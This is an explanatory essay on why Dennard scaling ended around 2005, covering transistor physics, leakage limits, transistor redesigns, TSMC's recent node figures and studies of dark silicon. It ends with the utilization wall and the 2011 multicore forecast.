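# The end of Dennard scaling, dark silicon and the turn to specialized accelerators

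## Background: what a transistor costs to run, and the question

Dennard scaling is a rule about how much power a computer chip uses as its transistors shrink. Transistors are microscopic electrical switches, and a modern chip computes with billions of them. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) that shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion makes it switch faster, and that a chip full of the smaller transistors draws no more power per square millimetre than the old one.

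Chipmakers more or less followed the rule until about 2005. Then the supply voltage stopped falling while transistors kept shrinking. Chips came to hold more transistors than they could run at full speed without overheating, which engineers call dark silicon. Designers began using the extra transistors for accelerators, which are processors specialized for one kind of work. The chips that train and run today's AI systems are accelerators.

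### The transistor as a switch

The transistor in almost every digital chip is a MOSFET, short for metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor. It has two contacts in a piece of silicon, the source and the drain, and the silicon between them does not conduct on its own. A third contact, the gate, sits above that gap, separated from it by a very thin layer of insulator. When the gate voltage is high enough, its electric field pulls electrons to the surface of the silicon, where they form a channel that lets current flow. When the voltage is removed, the channel disappears. The gate voltage at which the transistor turns on is called the threshold voltage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Annotated Slides*, from a course on digital circuits, puts it at around 0.5 volts, while the online textbook chapter *Static and Dynamic Power Dissipation, Leakage Currents* gives 0.2 to 0.3 volts for many recent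 chips.

The gate and the silicon under it are two conductors separated by an insulator, so they form a capacitor, a device that stores charge. Turning the transistor on or off requires filling or emptying that capacitor, and this accounts for most of the energy a chip uses.

A transistor of this sort is n-type, and it turns on when its gate voltage is high. Swapping the materials gives a p-type transistor, which turns on when its gate voltage is low. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the standard way of building digital chips, pairs the two types. The simplest example is an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. A p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, an n-type transistor connects it to ground (zero volts), and the same input drives both gates. When the input is 0, the p-type transistor is on and the n-type is off, so the output charges to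 the supply voltage and reads as a 1. When the input is 1, the p-type transistor is off and the n-type is on, so the output discharges to 0. Larger circuits follow the same pattern. For example, with two n-type transistors in series on the ground side and two p-type transistors in parallel on the supply side, the output falls to 0 only when both inputs are 1.

In either state one side of the pair is off, so no path runs from the supply to ground and the circuit uses almost no power while it holds its value. Frank Wanlass and C. T. Sah of Fairchild showed this in 1963, according to the Computer History Museum's *Complementary MOS Circuit Configuration is Invented*. CMOS was slow at first, and its early mass market was digital watches and other battery-powered devices. By 1978 it could match its competitors for speed, and once chips held hundreds of thousands of transistors, it offered the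 best way to manage the heat. So the industry has changed its basic circuit technology because of power before, when it adopted CMOS.

### The power equation

The power a CMOS chip draws is, to a good approximation,

P = a·C·V²·f + V·I(leak)

P is power in watts. C is the total capacitance of the chip's transistors and wires, in farads. V is the supply voltage. The clock frequency, f, is the number of clock ticks per second. The activity factor, a, is the fraction of ticks on which an average piece of that capacitance both charges and discharges. I(leak) is the leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off.

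The V² in the first term comes from the way a capacitor charges. To raise an output from 0 to V, the supply delivers a charge of C·V at voltage V, which uses energy C·V². Half of this turns to heat in the p-type transistor during charging. The capacitor stores the other half, which turns to heat in the n-type transistor when the output falls again. Multiplying C·V² by the number of such cycles per second, a·f, gives the first term. Harvey Mudd College's *Lecture 7* gives an activity factor, a, of 1 for the clock signal and about 0.1 for typical logic. The equation leaves out the power lost in a brief short circuit when both transistors of a pair are partly on during a change. Harvey Mudd's slides put this loss at under 10% of switching power, and the textbook chapter puts it at 10 to 20%.

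The same lecture works through a chip with a billion transistors, running at 1 volt and 1 gigahertz on a manufacturing process of the mid-2000s. Its 50 million logic transistors have a combined capacitance of 27 nanofarads and an activity factor of 0.1. The other 950 million sit in memory, with 171 nanofarads and an activity factor of only 0.02. Switching power is then (0.1 × 27 + 0.02 × 171) nanofarads × 1² × 1 gigahertz, or about 6.1 watts. Leakage adds 0.86 watts. (A real chip would draw more, because the exercise ignores the wires.)

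Halving the frequency alone cuts switching power to about 3.1 watts, and halving only the capacitance or only the activity saves the same amount. Halving the voltage alone cuts switching power to 1.5 watts. Lowering the voltage by just 30%, to 0.7 volts, saves about as much power as running the whole chip at half speed.

However, a transistor with less voltage on its gate passes less current, so it fills the next capacitor more slowly. It cannot keep up the same clock speed unless its threshold voltage comes down too, and a lower threshold means more leakage. For a long time leakage was small enough to ignore.

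### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the names of nodes

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling is the rule that power per unit of chip area stays constant if the voltage shrinks along with the transistors.

People often confuse Moore's law with Dennard scaling because the two held together for thirty years, but they have different origins. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, was writing about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He estimated that components were cheapest to make with about 50 on a chip, noted that this number had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*). The 1965 article discusses heat only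 briefly. Moore thought it would not be a problem, because smaller dimensions would allow higher speed at the same power per unit area.

Nine years later Dennard and colleagues showed how to do this. The manufacturer divides the voltage and every length in a transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, by some factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of the impurities that make the silicon conduct by κ. Capacitance then falls by a factor of κ and V² by a factor of κ². The circuit switches κ times faster, so f can rise by a factor of κ. By the first term of the power equation, each circuit uses 1/κ × 1/κ² × κ = 1/κ² of its old power. It also takes up 1/κ² of its old area, so power per unit area does not change, and the cooling problem is, in the words of the 1974 paper, "essentially unchanged" however many circuits go on the chip.

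The IBM group tested the idea with κ = 5. They started with a transistor that had a channel 5 micrometres long and a threshold of about 2 volts, then built one with a 1-micrometre channel, an insulator one-fifth as thick and one-fifth the voltage. When they plotted the small device's current and voltage on scales reduced by five, the curves lay close to those of the large one. In principle, a chip of the smaller devices could hold 25 times as many circuits in the same area, each five times faster, with the same total power.

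Moore's law does not require the voltage to fall. If the voltage stays constant, transistors can keep getting smaller and more numerous, but the V² term no longer shrinks to offset their number, so power per unit area rises with every generation unless something else changes. This has been roughly the situation since 2005. Greaves (2018), in *90 Nanometer Gate Length*, a page of Cambridge lecture notes, puts the practical minimum near 1 volt, below which leakage in silicon CMOS grows steeply.

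The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and names it by a length, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. Through the 1970s and 1980s, that length was the length of the transistor's gate, which was about half the spacing between the chip's finest wires. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, and since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half, twice as many transistors fitted in the same area. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by Samuel K. Moore (2020) in *IEEE Spectrum*, traces how the names stopped matching these dimensions. At the 130 nm node, the gates were 70 nm long. When Intel reached 22 nm in 2011, its gates were 26 nm long and its wires had a half-spacing of 40 nm. The industry's own technology roadmap, quoted by EDACafe (2020), criticizes the fact that a node's name had become simply 70% of the name before it. MIT's slides still incorrectly describe the 14 in "14 nm" as the length of the channel.

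The density gain from a new node therefore has to be looked up, and lately it has been much less than a doubling. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production at its 2 nm node in 2025. It advertises 1.2 times the logic density of a late 3 nm process for an improved version, N2P, and 1.15 times the density over a whole chip. The Belgian research centre imec expects the distance between neighbouring gates to stay at 42 nm across several future nodes, from A10 to A5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Further density would have to come from stacking transistors and moving the power wiring to the back of the chip.

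### Accelerators and the alternatives to CMOS

An ordinary processor, or CPU, can run any program because it reads and carries out a list of simple instructions, but this flexibility uses a lot of energy. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) estimates that fetching and interpreting an instruction takes between 10 and 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation such as an addition. An accelerator is a processor that avoids much of this energy use by specializing in a class of computations. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as an accelerator for drawing images and now does most of the world's AI computing. Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is more specialized and is designed around the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

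More specialized hardware can save more energy, but it takes more work to develop. Dally and colleagues programmed a GPU in one day to run a standard algorithm for comparing gene sequences, and it was 25 times as energy-efficient as a CPU. After two months of work, an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture, was four times as efficient as the GPU. A chip with the same circuit fixed permanently in silicon was 16 times as efficient as the FPGA, but such a chip costs a great deal to design and can do nothing else. They also found that a GPU with one added special instruction would match the fixed chip.

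All of these are still CMOS. A non-CMOS paradigm is a way of computing that replaces the CMOS switch or does without it. The "Beyond CMOS" chapter of the field's main forecast, the IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2024), surveys emerging devices and novel architectures, and the alternatives fall roughly into those two groups.

Some are new switches. Samuel Moore's article mentions transistors made of carbon nanotubes, transistors made of semiconductors a few atoms thick, such as tungsten disulfide, and micromechanical relays, which open and close a physical contact. With any of these, the rest of computing could stay largely as it is, because the chip would still work in 0s and 1s. Programmers might never notice the change. But the new switch has to compete at the same job with the silicon transistor, which has been refined for half a century.

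Others change how the computing happens. Photonic computers carry numbers as light and multiply them by passing the light through optical components. Analog computers represent numbers with continuous quantities, such as currents, so applying a voltage across a resistor performs a multiplication by Ohm's law. Quantum computers use the states of quantum systems and could greatly speed up particular problems. Superconducting computers are harder to classify. They run a few degrees above absolute zero, where some metals lose all electrical resistance. Most designs still use 0s and 1s and in that respect only replace the switch, but they need their own circuits and a refrigerator, so they couldn't be added to an existing chip.

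The word "alternative" can also mislead, because CMOS factories make several of these machines. A foundry can etch the light channels of a photonic chip into a silicon wafer with much the same tools it uses for transistors. An analog processor may consist entirely of ordinary CMOS transistors that carry graded signals. If such a machine succeeds, how much of the credit should go to a rival of CMOS and how much to CMOS manufacturing is debatable.

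Did the end of voltage scaling improve the chances of non-CMOS computing? It may have, because while Dennard scaling lasted, a customer could wait two years and get a faster chip at no extra power, and any rival technology had to beat that improvement. IEEE Computer Society's *The End of Moore's Law* (2017) predicted that research would move from miniaturization to new devices and new architectures. Much of the effort and money went to accelerators, which are new architectures but still use CMOS transistors.

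Whether that leaves room for anything else depends on where accelerators' recent gains came from. If they came mostly from having more transistors, they will slow as Moore's law slows. If they came from better design, the answer depends on whether specialization is running out of improvements to make, since a designer can remove the overhead from a processor only once.

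## Why supply voltage stopped falling

The 1974 scaling rules hold the electric field inside the transistor constant. The field across the gate insulator is the voltage divided by the insulator's thickness. If a manufacturer shrinks both by the same factor, S, electrons in the channel feel the same force as before, and the silicon behaves as it did in the larger device. (The 1974 paper wrote this factor as κ. Most later texts use S.)

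The other rules follow from this one. When a transistor is on, its current is roughly proportional to W·V²/(L·t), where W and L are the width and length of the channel, V is the voltage and t is the thickness of the insulator. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* starts from this formula. Dividing all four quantities by S divides the numerator by S³ and the denominator by S², so the current falls to 1/S of its old value.

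Capacitance is proportional to W·L/t, so it also falls to 1/S. Filling the capacitor takes a charge of C·V, which falls to 1/S². A current 1/S as large delivers that charge in 1/S of the time, so the clock can run S times faster. In the power equation, these factors cancel the S²-fold rise in transistor density, so power density does not change.

Each generation usually cuts lengths by 30%, so S is about 1.4. The table shows one such generation, first under Dennard's rules and then with the voltage fixed.

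| Relative to the previous generation | Dennard's rules | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power density | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

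With the voltage fixed and the clock still rising, power density roughly doubles every generation and rises about 7.5 times over three. Freezing the clock slows the growth to 1.4 times per generation, but leaves some of the transistors' potential speed unused. According to the simple theory in Kogge (2018), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a smaller transistor at an unchanged voltage can switch S² times faster, where S is the scaling factor of about 1.4 per generation. Using all of that speed would multiply power density by S³, or about 2.7, each generation.

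### The 60 millivolt limit

Leakage is mostly a thermal effect. An energy barrier separates the source from the channel, and the gate voltage raises or lowers it. Electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and a few have enough to cross the barrier even when the gate is off. Their share falls by a factor of e each time the barrier rises by kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts.

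To cut leakage tenfold, the barrier has to rise by kT/q times the natural logarithm of 10, which at room temperature is 26 × 2.3, or about 60 millivolts. The change in gate voltage needed to do this is called the subthreshold swing. It is 60 millivolts at best, when each millivolt on the gate moves the barrier by a full millivolt. In a real transistor, the silicon underneath and the nearby drain also influence the barrier, so the gate voltage has to change by more. The minimum swing also rises with temperature, to about 74 millivolts at 100 °C, a realistic temperature for a busy chip.

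At a swing of 60 millivolts, lowering the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts raises leakage by a factor of 10^(100/60), or about 46. If all the leakage in the Harvey Mudd exercise ran through the transistors' channels, this change would raise it from 0.86 watts to about 40, several times the chip's switching power.

Leakage did not matter in 1974. The IBM group's small transistor had a threshold of about 0.4 volts, which is more than six swings, so at zero gate voltage it passed less than a millionth of its threshold current. At a threshold of 0.2 volts the fraction is about one in two thousand, which adds up across the billions of transistors on a modern chip. Manufacturers can choose to shrink dimensions and voltages, but kT/q depends only on temperature. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and other engineers from Stanford, Intel and IBM, notes that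 Dennard pointed this out in the original paper.

Better manufacturing cannot get an ordinary transistor past the 60 millivolt limit at room temperature. Cooling the chip would lower the limit, and IBM researchers have considered it. Some experimental switches are also designed to beat it.

Lowering only the supply voltage would slow the chip considerably. The current through an "on" transistor is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the supply and threshold voltages. With a supply of 1 volt and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the difference is 0.7 volts. Lowering the supply to 0.7 volts reduces the difference to 0.4 volts and cuts the current to about a third. The transistor has 30% less charge to move but still takes about twice as long to move it. Lowering the threshold in proportion, to 0.21 volts, would avoid most of that slowdown but multiply the leakage by about 32.

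### Balancing leakage against switching energy

Horowitz and colleagues treated the choice of supply and threshold voltages as an optimization problem. A designer can make a circuit faster by raising the supply voltage, which increases switching energy, or by lowering the threshold voltage, which increases leakage. Suppose that a 1% gain in speed takes two extra units of energy through the supply and one through the threshold. The designer can then lower the threshold enough to gain 1% and lower the supply enough to lose it again, and the circuit runs at its original speed on one unit less energy. Such adjustments save energy until both ways of gaining speed require the same extra energy. Each supply voltage therefore has one best threshold, and each target speed has one best pair of voltages.

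For a simple inverter on a 90 nm process at 80 °C, the calculated best threshold voltage was 182 millivolts at a 1-volt supply, 183 at 0.85 volts and 189 at 0.7 volts. It changed much only at 0.55 volts, where it rose to 321 millivolts. The best threshold therefore does not fall with the supply voltage, although Dennard's rules require it to. The extra energy needed for a given gain in speed was about 60 times as high at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

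Energy use is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, a result Horowitz and colleagues take from earlier work by Nose and Sakurai. Any ratio from 20% to 100% keeps energy use within 10% of that minimum. Chipmakers let leakage grow on purpose in the early 2000s, because a chip with less leakage would have needed a higher supply voltage to run at the same speed and would have used more power in total.

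Dennard himself came to the same view. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) placed the turning point at the 90 nm generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. They wrote that lowering both the supply and threshold voltages for the next generation would raise total power at a given performance.

A supply of about 1 volt was the best choice for a chip that had to be fast, not a hard floor. In IBM's measurements, energy per operation was roughly proportional to the supply voltage raised to the power of 2.5, so a chip running at 0.7 volts would use about 60% less energy per operation than one at 1 volt. It would also run more slowly, so doing the same work in the same time would take more chips, or more processors on each chip. Dennard, Cai and Kumar suggested this approach.

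However, manufacturing differences between transistors make low voltages harder to use. Dennard, Cai and Kumar reported a tenfold spread in leakage between chips, which corresponds to about 100 millivolts of variation in the threshold voltage. This variation raises the average leakage. If one transistor's threshold is 60 millivolts too low and its neighbour's is 60 millivolts too high, the first leaks ten times as much as intended and the second a tenth as much, so the pair averages about five times the intended leakage. Designers therefore set thresholds higher than they would like, and then need a higher supply voltage to recover the speed. IBM estimated that a chip without this variation could do the same work at the same speed with half the energy. Memory cells are affected most, because small mismatches between their transistors make them lose data at low voltage.

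### What happened to voltage and clock speed

Supply voltages had never followed Dennard's rules exactly. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four generations, the industry kept them at 5 volts so that new chips would work with old systems. Horowitz and colleagues explain that this was possible because the industry had just moved to CMOS, which used roughly a tenth of the power of the older technology. Starting with the 0.5-micrometre generation, voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, reaching 2.5 volts at 0.25 micrometres and 1.3 volts at 0.13. After that, the decline slowed or stopped. At the old rate, supply voltage would have reached 0.32 volts at the 32 nm node, which is about the threshold voltage of some chips.

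Kogge's lecture reproduces the supply voltages for high-performance processors from the industry's 2013 roadmap, which were projections for the later years.

| Year | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage (volts) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Supply voltage fell by 0.7 volts from 2000 to 2005 and by 0.4 volts from 2005 to 2024. In the same roadmap, feature size shrinks from 32 nm in 2005 to 7.4 nm in 2024. Under Dennard's rules, that shrinkage would have lowered the supply voltage from 1.1 volts to about 0.25.

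Kogge estimates that shrinking transistor dimensions by a factor of S lowered supply voltage by a factor of S^0.7 before 2004, but by only S^0.2 afterwards. If clock frequency had kept rising in proportion to S, power density would have grown by about 22% per generation before 2004 and by about 70% afterwards. He also estimates that the energy of one switching event fell about 330-fold between the late 1980s and the 90 nm generation, and projects only about a further 15-fold fall by the mid-2020s.

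Design choices also contributed to the problem. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density in microprocessors had already risen 30-fold while voltage was still roughly following Dennard's scaling rules. Designers had been doubling clock frequency each generation, when faster transistors alone would have raised it about 1.4 times. They did this largely by splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less work was done in each clock cycle. By the time voltage stopped falling, chips were already producing much of the heat that their cooling could remove.

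The second obstacle was the gate insulator. Dennard's rules require it to get thinner along with the transistor's other dimensions, and by the mid-2000s it was about four atomic layers thick. Electrons tunnel through an insulator that thin, and this quantum effect grows exponentially as the insulator gets thinner. Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote in 2006 that thinning had come to an end unless a new material could be made to work.

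Intel gave the clearest sign of the change in May 2004, when it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 processor. Tejas was meant to run at much higher clock speeds, and its heat had become too hard to manage. Intel moved instead to chips with two processors, or cores. Kogge dates the end of the old pattern to the same year, because clock speeds in the ten largest supercomputers then levelled off or fell while the number of cores per chip rose sharply. Shape of Code dates the stall to 2007. The Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 gigahertz by the end of 2004, and two decades later the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

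### High-k gates, FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors

Transistors kept getting smaller because manufacturers redesigned them three times, starting with the gate insulator. A gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance, which rises with the insulator's permittivity (its k, a measure of how strongly the material responds to an electric field) and falls with the insulator's thickness. From 2007, manufacturers replaced silicon dioxide with materials such as hafnium oxide, whose k is roughly five times as high. A layer several times as thick then gives the same capacitance, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it. High-k insulators did not reduce the number of electrons crossing the barrier from source to drain, so the threshold voltage stayed where it was.

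The second redesign dealt with the gate's loss of control over the channel. In a flat transistor, the gate sits on top of the channel. As the channel gets shorter, the drain's voltage begins to lower the barrier that the gate is meant to maintain. Current leaks along paths deep in the silicon, where the gate has little effect, and the swing grows well beyond 60 millivolts. A FinFET makes the channel a thin vertical fin and wraps the gate around three of its sides, so that no part of the fin is far from the gate. Intel introduced it in 2011 with its 22 nm chips.

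As an illustration, a flat transistor with a swing of 100 millivolts and a threshold of 0.3 volts has a threshold of three swings, so its leakage is a thousandth of the current at threshold. If a fin reduces the swing to 70 millivolts, three swings come to only 0.21 volts, and the designer can lower both the threshold and the supply by 90 millivolts without increasing that ratio. The roadmap's drop from 1.0 to 0.8 volts came in the years when FinFETs arrived, and this gain explains how voltages got below the 1 volt or so that engineers had treated as the practical minimum. But a designer can make this reduction only once, because even a perfect swing of 60 millivolts would put three swings at 0.18 volts, just 30 millivolts lower.

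Gate-all-around transistors take the same idea as far as it can go, because the gate surrounds the channel on every side. The channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, called nanosheets, each wrapped by the gate. TSMC adopted this type of transistor at its 2 nm node, N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* credits the design with better control of the channel, less leakage and room for smaller transistors. Its main benefit is that the gate can be shortened further without worsening the swing.

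Dennard, Cai and Kumar warned in 2006 that the structures then under study would "only offer incremental benefit in performance". They were right as far as the old gains of Dennard scaling were concerned. Each redesign removed a source of leakage caused by shrinking transistors and brought the device closer to the ideal switch that the 1974 rules assumed, but the 60 millivolt limit applies to that switch too.

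### Backside power delivery

Low voltage also increases the power lost in the wires that supply the transistors. Power is voltage times current, so a 700-watt chip draws 1,000 amperes at 0.7 volts but would draw only 140 at 5 volts. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. It also grows with the wire's resistance, and making a wire narrower and thinner by a factor of S multiplies its resistance per millimetre by S², which doubles it at every full shrink. This resistance lowers the voltage that reaches the transistors. If they need 0.7 volts and the wires lose 50 millivolts, the chip has to take in 0.75 volts and uses about 7% more power for the same work.

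Until recently, power and signal wires shared the limited space on the front of the chip. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the silicon wafer, where they can be thick and short. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, connects directly to each transistor's source and drain. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* describes it as one of the most intricate designs of its kind. The transistors are similar to those of N2.

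Intel was first to backside power and is shipping it on its 18A process, according to *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026). TSMC will introduce it with A16, which it aims to have ready for production in 2026. In mid-November A16 was still a target and had brought in no revenue. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reported after TSMC's October earnings call that how fast A16 grows will depend on customers' product schedules. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said tight electricity supplies would not push more customers towards backside power. Some AI accelerators may use it, but phones do not need it.

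### What a new node offers in 2026

For each node, TSMC publishes the power saved at the same speed, the speed gained at the same power, and the increase in transistor density. The first two are alternatives, because a transistor that is faster at a given voltage can either run faster or match the old speed at a lower voltage, which saves power because dynamic power is proportional to V². The table compares TSMC's figures with what one generation of Dennard scaling would give.

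| Step | Power saved at equal speed | Speed gained at equal power | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rules, S = 1.4 | 64% | 40%, at half the power | 2 times | |
| N16 to N7 | up to 55% | up to 30% | 3 times (logic only) | 2018 |
| N3E to N2 | 25–30% | 10–15% | 1.15 times | late 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | 15–20% | 8–10% | up to 1.10 times | due in 2026 |
| N2 to A14 | 25–30% | 10–15% | nearly 1.2 times | due in 2028 |

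N16, N7 and N3E are TSMC's 16 nm, 7 nm and late 3 nm processes, and N2P is an improved N2. The step from N16 to N7 is not quite a fair comparison because it skips TSMC's 10 nm process. The figures also come from TSMC, which sells these processes and chose the circuits.

N2 brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% a quarter earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. The A14 figures in the table come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where Wei also said that it now takes five to seven years to develop such a node and bring it to full production. In the autumn TSMC compared A14 with N2P instead and reported 14% more speed or 23% less power, with logic 23% denser. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026)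 puts A14's first trial production in the second half of 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028.

Later steps are smaller. TSMC (2026) announced in April that A13, a smaller version of A14, will save 6% of a chip's area. A13 is due in 2029, along with A12, which adds backside power to A14. N2U, due in 2028, makes logic 2 to 3% denser than N2P.

Some of these gains do not come from better transistors. TSMC hopes to make the logic in high-performance chips 2.3 times as energy-efficient between N3P, a 3 nm process, and A12. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* lists the contributions as process improvements, joint tuning of circuit layouts and manufacturing, and changes to the chip designs. Under Dennard's rules, the energy of a switching event fell by a factor of S³, or about 2.7, in a single generation without designers having to change anything.

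According to TSMC's figures, moving a design to N2 at the same clock speed cuts its power by 25 to 30% and packs the circuits 1.15 times as tightly, so power per square millimetre falls by 14 to 20%. From N16 to N7 it rose by about 35%, because density tripled while power per circuit only halved. Power per square millimetre now falls at a constant clock speed largely because circuit density has almost stopped growing. If the design uses N2's extra speed instead, it runs 10 to 15% faster and uses about 15% more power per square millimetre.

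## How a power limit leaves part of a chip dark

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and its cooling can carry away only so much. Manufacturers therefore give each chip a thermal design power, or TDP, which is the most heat it may produce in steady use. The chip's temperature is roughly the temperature of the incoming air plus the chip's power times the thermal resistance between the chip and the air. If the silicon has to stay below 85 °C and the air arrives at 35 °C, a 100-watt chip needs a thermal resistance of at most 0.5 degrees per watt. Leakage rises with temperature, as *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) notes, so a chip that exceeds its temperature limit produces even more heat.

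### The utilization wall

Suppose a chip uses exactly its power budget when every circuit runs at full speed, and its design moves to the next process node with lengths cut by a factor of S = 1.4 and the voltage and chip size unchanged. If the clock speeds up along with the transistors, power density rises by a factor of S², or 1.96, so the budget can run only 1/S² of the chip, about 51%. If the designer keeps the old clock speed, power density rises by a factor of S, or 1.4, and about 71% of the chip can run.

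| Generations at constant voltage | Active share, clock rising 1.4 times each generation | Active share, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 71% |
| 2 | 26% | 51% |
| 3 | 13% | 36% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 19% |

Both choices do 1.4 times the old work within the power budget. At the old clock speed, 71% of the transistors can run, and there are 1.96 times as many as before. At the higher clock speed, fewer transistors run but each does more. Under Dennard's rules, the chip would have done 2.7 times the old work. A power budget allows a certain number of switching events per second, each using C·V² of energy, and when V is fixed that energy falls only as much as C does.

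In *Conservation Cores* (2010), Venkatesh, Sampson and colleagues derived this result and named it the utilization wall. To check it, they used commercial design tools to lay out 64-bit adders in TSMC's 90 nm and 45 nm processes. They calculated that a 300 mm² chip full of these adders, all running at top speed, would draw 455 watts at 90 nm and 1,225 watts at 45 nm. With a budget of 80 watts, 17.6% of the 90 nm chip could run, but only 6.5% of the 45 nm chip. Using industry projections for 32 nm, they expected 3.3%. In *GreenDroid*, Goulding repeated the calculation for a 40 mm² phone chip with a 3-watt budget and got 5.0%, 1.8% and 0.9% for the same three nodes.

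These percentages exaggerate how dark real chips were, because most circuits in a real chip switch during only a small share of clock cycles. The trend matters more, and the active share fell about 2.7-fold over two generations, less than the fourfold drop the theory predicts. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the difference to adjustments TSMC made to its transistors and circuit layouts over that period.

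In *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, Taylor (2012) illustrates the designer's options with a 65 nm chip that has four cores running at 1.8 gigahertz. At 32 nm, two generations later, 16 such cores fit in the same area. Within the original power budget, the chip could run four cores at 3.6 gigahertz, eight at 1.8 or all sixteen at 0.9. Taylor observed that the industry had chosen eight cores at about the old speed. Chipmakers had been expected to double the number of cores every generation, but they were increasing it by a factor of only about 1.4.

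### The 2011 forecast

The best-known study of dark silicon, *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011), examined whether adding cores could keep computers improving at the old rate. It combined models of transistors, single cores and whole chips to project chip performance over five generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm.

The transistor model had two versions. One took its clock speed, voltage and capacitance figures from the industry's 2010 roadmap, the ITRS, and the other used more conservative predictions by Shekhar Borkar of Intel.

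To model a single core, the group collected the performance, power and area of 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nm. They fitted curves through the best of these to find the least power and the least area a core needs to reach a given speed. On the power curve, doubling a core's score on a standard speed test from 15 to 30 raises its power from about 7 watts to about 18. They then used the transistor model to scale the curves to each later node.

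The whole-chip model fitted as many of these cores as possible within 111 mm² and 125 watts, the area and power of the four cores in a fast 2008 Intel processor. Caches and other shared parts did not count towards either limit. The model also covered chips with many small cores like a GPU's, and chips that mix one large core with many small ones. The group searched for the best design for each of the 12 programs in PARSEC, a standard collection that includes video encoding, fluid simulation and option pricing.

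Amdahl's law limits how much a program gains from more cores. If a fraction f of its work can be spread across N cores and the rest has to run on one, the speedup is 1/((1 − f) + f/N). A program with f = 0.75 can never run more than four times faster, however many cores it gets, while one with f = 0.99 can in principle run up to 100 times faster. In the PARSEC programs, f ranged from 0.75 to 0.9999.

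One of the paper's examples applies its model to a core from a 45 nm Intel laptop processor, which takes up 22.3 mm² and uses 15.6 watts. Under the ITRS forecast, the same core at 8 nm would take up 0.71 mm² and use 1.88 watts. About 156 of these cores would fit in 111 mm², but a 125-watt limit would allow only 67 to run at once, leaving 57% of the area dark. Under the conservative forecast, each core would use about 3.4 watts, so only 36 could run and 77% of the area would be dark.

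| | ITRS forecast | Conservative forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed at 8 nm (45 nm = 1) | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Supply voltage at 8 nm (45 nm = 1) | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Power of the same core at 8 nm (45 nm = 1) | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Expected year of 8 nm | 2024 | 2018 |
| Average speedup by 8 nm, best designs | 7.9 times | 3.7 times |
| Speedup if performance doubled every generation | 32 times | 32 times |
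| Year when dark silicon dominates CPU-like chips | 2021 | 2016 |
| Year when dark silicon dominates GPU-like chips | 2015 | 2012 |

Under the ITRS forecast, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. Under both forecasts, dark silicon comes to dominate at the 11 nm node for CPU-like chips and at 22 nm for GPU-like ones. The years in the last two rows differ only because the forecasts assume different dates for these nodes.

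*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), a shorter version by the same group, gives the shortfall as a 24-fold gap under the ITRS forecast and a 28-fold gap under the conservative one. These figures are differences (32 − 7.9 ≈ 24 and 32 − 3.7 ≈ 28). As a ratio, performance would fall short by a factor of about 4 under the ITRS forecast and about 9 under the conservative one. The speedup per generation would be about 1.5 times and 1.3 times respectively, compared with the 1.4 that the utilization wall predicts.

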